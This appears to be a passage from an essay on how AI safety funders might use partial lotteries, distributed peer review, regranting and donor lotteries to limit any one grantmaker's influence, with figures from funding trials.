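Grantmakers' limited time is another reason to favour active grantmaking. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. In the worked example, two readers each spend perhaps half an hour on every proposal, or 280 hours in all, to give away $1 million. At Coefficient's rate, full-time grantmakers could direct about $4 million in other grants in that time. A small-grants lottery therefore makes sense only with part-time readers from outside the large funders. Even then, its $1 million would equal about 0.1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient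 expects to give to AI work in 2026.

Grantmakers can still improve proposals under a partial lottery. They could send every applicant a few questions and allow a week for revisions before readers score the proposals, or offer the winners advice with no conditions attached. A large grant to a new organisation may need months of negotiation, but a $25,000 project usually needs much less.

A funder could also create the competition that a draw requires by separating the design of a project from the choice of who runs it. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, points out that most applicants have to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that they are the right person to run it. She suggests that funders publish finished project plans and ask people to apply to carry them out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something similar. It pays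 $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and helps find someone to lead the work, who need not be the author.

If a funder wanted three independent attempts to repeat an important experiment and 20 competent teams applied, it could reasonably pick three of them by lottery. The grantmaker would still choose which experiment to repeat, based on their own taste.

### Embarrassment, excuses and the donors' wishes

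Funders who have used lotteries worry about how lotteries look. In the 2021 interviews reported by Times Higher Education, one leader imagined newspapers accusing the funder of gambling with research money. Leaders also called the time savings negligible, and another said reviewers had to spend time finding projects so bad that it would be damaging if the draw picked them. James Wilsdon, who ran the study with Helen Buckley Woods, said a lottery makes funders admit how much chance already affects their decisions, which weakens their claim to authority as experts.

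The record since then is mostly reassuring, though these fears have some basis. The Volkswagen Foundation reported no complaints from applicants about its draw, and the British Academy has extended its own. A private AI safety funder does not have to defend itself to taxpayers, but it must keep the trust of its donors and applicants, and it would look foolish if it funded an obviously bad project by lot. Funders usually guard against this by setting a quality bar high enough that they would be willing to defend any project above it.

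A draw can also excuse poor judgement. One Leeds applicant accused reviewers of "abdicating difficult decisions about funding", and a grantmaker whose project failed could blame the lottery. Publishing the marks makes that harder, because they show that somebody judged every project in the pool good enough. The funder can also compare the marks with the results later, whereas many ordinary decisions leave no such record.

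Donors have the strongest claim to object, because they chose particular grantmakers for their judgement. Hazell stresses that a grantmaker must be a faithful steward of other people's money. Muehlhauser adds that Coefficient's staff have more than ten years of experience and access to private information about grantees. A grantmaker who began drawing lots without asking donors would be withholding the judgement they were paying for.

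A funder can ask its donors for permission to run a small draw with a sealed ranking. Donors have some reason to agree, because they rarely know whether their grantmakers' choices are better than another competent person's, and the draw could help them find out. If a donor understands this and still prefers the grantmaker's judgement, the fund should respect that.

### Other checks on one person's taste

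A draw is only one way to limit a grantmaker's influence, and most of the others throw away less information.

| Check | What it does better than a draw | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| More readers | Reduces individual errors and raises expected quality | Leanings that the readers share |
| Written criteria | Shows applicants and colleagues why a proposal lost | Differences in how people apply the criteria |
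| Applicants reviewing one another | Provides many readers without recruiting them | Rivalry, and preferences common among applicants |
| Several funders or regrantors | Gives a rejected project another judge | Overlap between the judges |
| One champion's right to fund | Rescues a project that only one person understands | Favouritism |
| Donor lottery | Makes careful research worthwhile for small donors | The winner's taste |

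Adding a third reader in the worked example would take another 140 hours and raise the reliability of the total from 0.31 to 0.40, which would increase the benefit of selecting by marks by about 14%. Adding a third reader only when the first two differ by three points or more would take fewer hours.

Written criteria would help most where applicants cannot tell what a funder wants. Kim spoke to grantmakers at major organisations and found no sign that they judged proposals against an explicit written strategy. But criteria can be crude. Leeds reviewers disliked having to answer yes or no when they meant "partly", and one participant thought a good idea could lose a point for being less well written than a weaker one.

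Letting a single reviewer fund a project they champion is almost the opposite of a lottery, because it gives one person more discretion in order to protect unusual ideas. If each of the eight readers in the worked example could fund one proposal a round, together they would control a fifth of the awards. Wang's study of conference papers found that a reviewer's unusual enthusiasm predicted citations no better than chance, so a fund that allows this should record how the chosen projects turn out.

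### Applicants as reviewers

The British and Volkswagen trials in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals used distributed peer review. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants, and nobody reads enough proposals to dominate the result. Of the applicants surveyed in the UK Metascience Unit's trial, 84% said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field and 88% said it had improved their grant writing.

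The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* reports that each reviewer under this method spent about 60% less time on reviewing than a panel member did, or 87% less once the panel meeting is included. But the work was spread among more people, and each application received at least three times as much reviewing time in total.

The same would be true in AI safety. If the 280 applicants in the worked example each reviewed seven proposals, at an hour apiece, they would spend 1,960 hours, seven times as many as the paired readers. Reliability would rise from 0.31 to about 0.61, well above what three readers could achieve. A fund could ask for fewer reviews, or use the method only for its larger grants.

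Applicants have doubts about being judged by their rivals. Coe reports that 66.2% of those surveyed in the British trial strongly or very strongly disagreed that this would give their application suitable reviewers. Volkswagen Foundation applicants were more favourable, with 83% of winners and 60% of losers positive about taking part in such a call again. Denecke (2025), in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*, lists reservations the foundation had before the results were in, including bias, lack of expertise, theft of ideas and "gaming the system".

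The most obvious way for applicants to game this kind of review is to mark down a competitor. A fund can remove the incentive by dividing the applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other's proposals. Leaks and theft of ideas are harder to prevent. Some AI safety proposals describe weaknesses in AI systems or contain other sensitive information, and a fund might not want to send them to seven strangers.

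The British government nevertheless plans to introduce the method in every UKRI research council, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. The method is probably a better first experiment than a lottery for an AI safety funder that mainly wants to reduce the effect of one person's taste, though a lottery is more useful against preferences that most of the field shares.

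### More people with their own budgets

Having several independent funders limits individual influence without anyone having to compromise. A project with a 20% chance at each of five funders has a 67% chance of winning at least one grant if their decisions are independent, but only a 20% chance if all five always agree.

Regranting is an easy way to add decision-makers. Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* that finding talented people and increasing the budgets of those who choose well is easier than expanding a foundation's staff. It hoped to raise $2 million, enough to give 40 people budgets of $50,000 each. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* says it looks for people with "taste, dealflow, and hustle". Regranting therefore draws on the taste of a larger and more varied group of people, whereas a lottery reduces the influence of taste on which projects get funded.

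Manifund's regrantors often back the same projects, so giving them separate budgets does not guarantee separate judgements. Different schemes also share judges. *Find funding fast* (2026) mentions that all three reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round were Manifund regrantors.

Funders sometimes disagree. Muehlhauser wrote that he did not know many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) latest grantees and had specific information that made him doubt some of the others. A commenter suggested that Coefficient share what it knows with SFF. That would prevent some mistakes but also make the two funders' decisions more alike. They would keep more of their independence if they shared facts about a project but kept their scores private until both had decided.

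### Drawing the decision-maker

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money, and one of them, drawn at random, recommends how to spend all of it. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to the amount given. Someone who puts $2,000 into a $100,000 lottery has a 2% chance of directing $100,000, so on average she directs $2,000, the same as if she had given it away herself.

A donor lottery is meant to save research time. Few people would spend two weeks investigating where to give $2,000, but it could be worth doing for $100,000. In the last lottery that Giving What We Can ran, 21 donors gave a total of $108,578, and one of them, who remained anonymous, won the right to direct $200,000. A benefactor had guaranteed the rest of the pot and held the remaining chances of winning. The charity has since stopped running the lottery, as it announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025).

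This donor lottery increased the influence of one person's taste, whereas a partial lottery limits it. Without the draw, 21 people would have decided separately and their individual leanings would have partly cancelled out, but instead one person's leanings applied to all the money. A comment under *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* makes a related objection, that a single winner will probably support fewer projects than the donors would have separately.

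A large funder could draw lots each year to decide which qualified grantmaker controls a particular budget. Applicants could not spend years cultivating the same person, and no one's preferences would shape the field for long. But for that year, the chosen grantmaker would be as free to follow her own taste as grantmakers are now.
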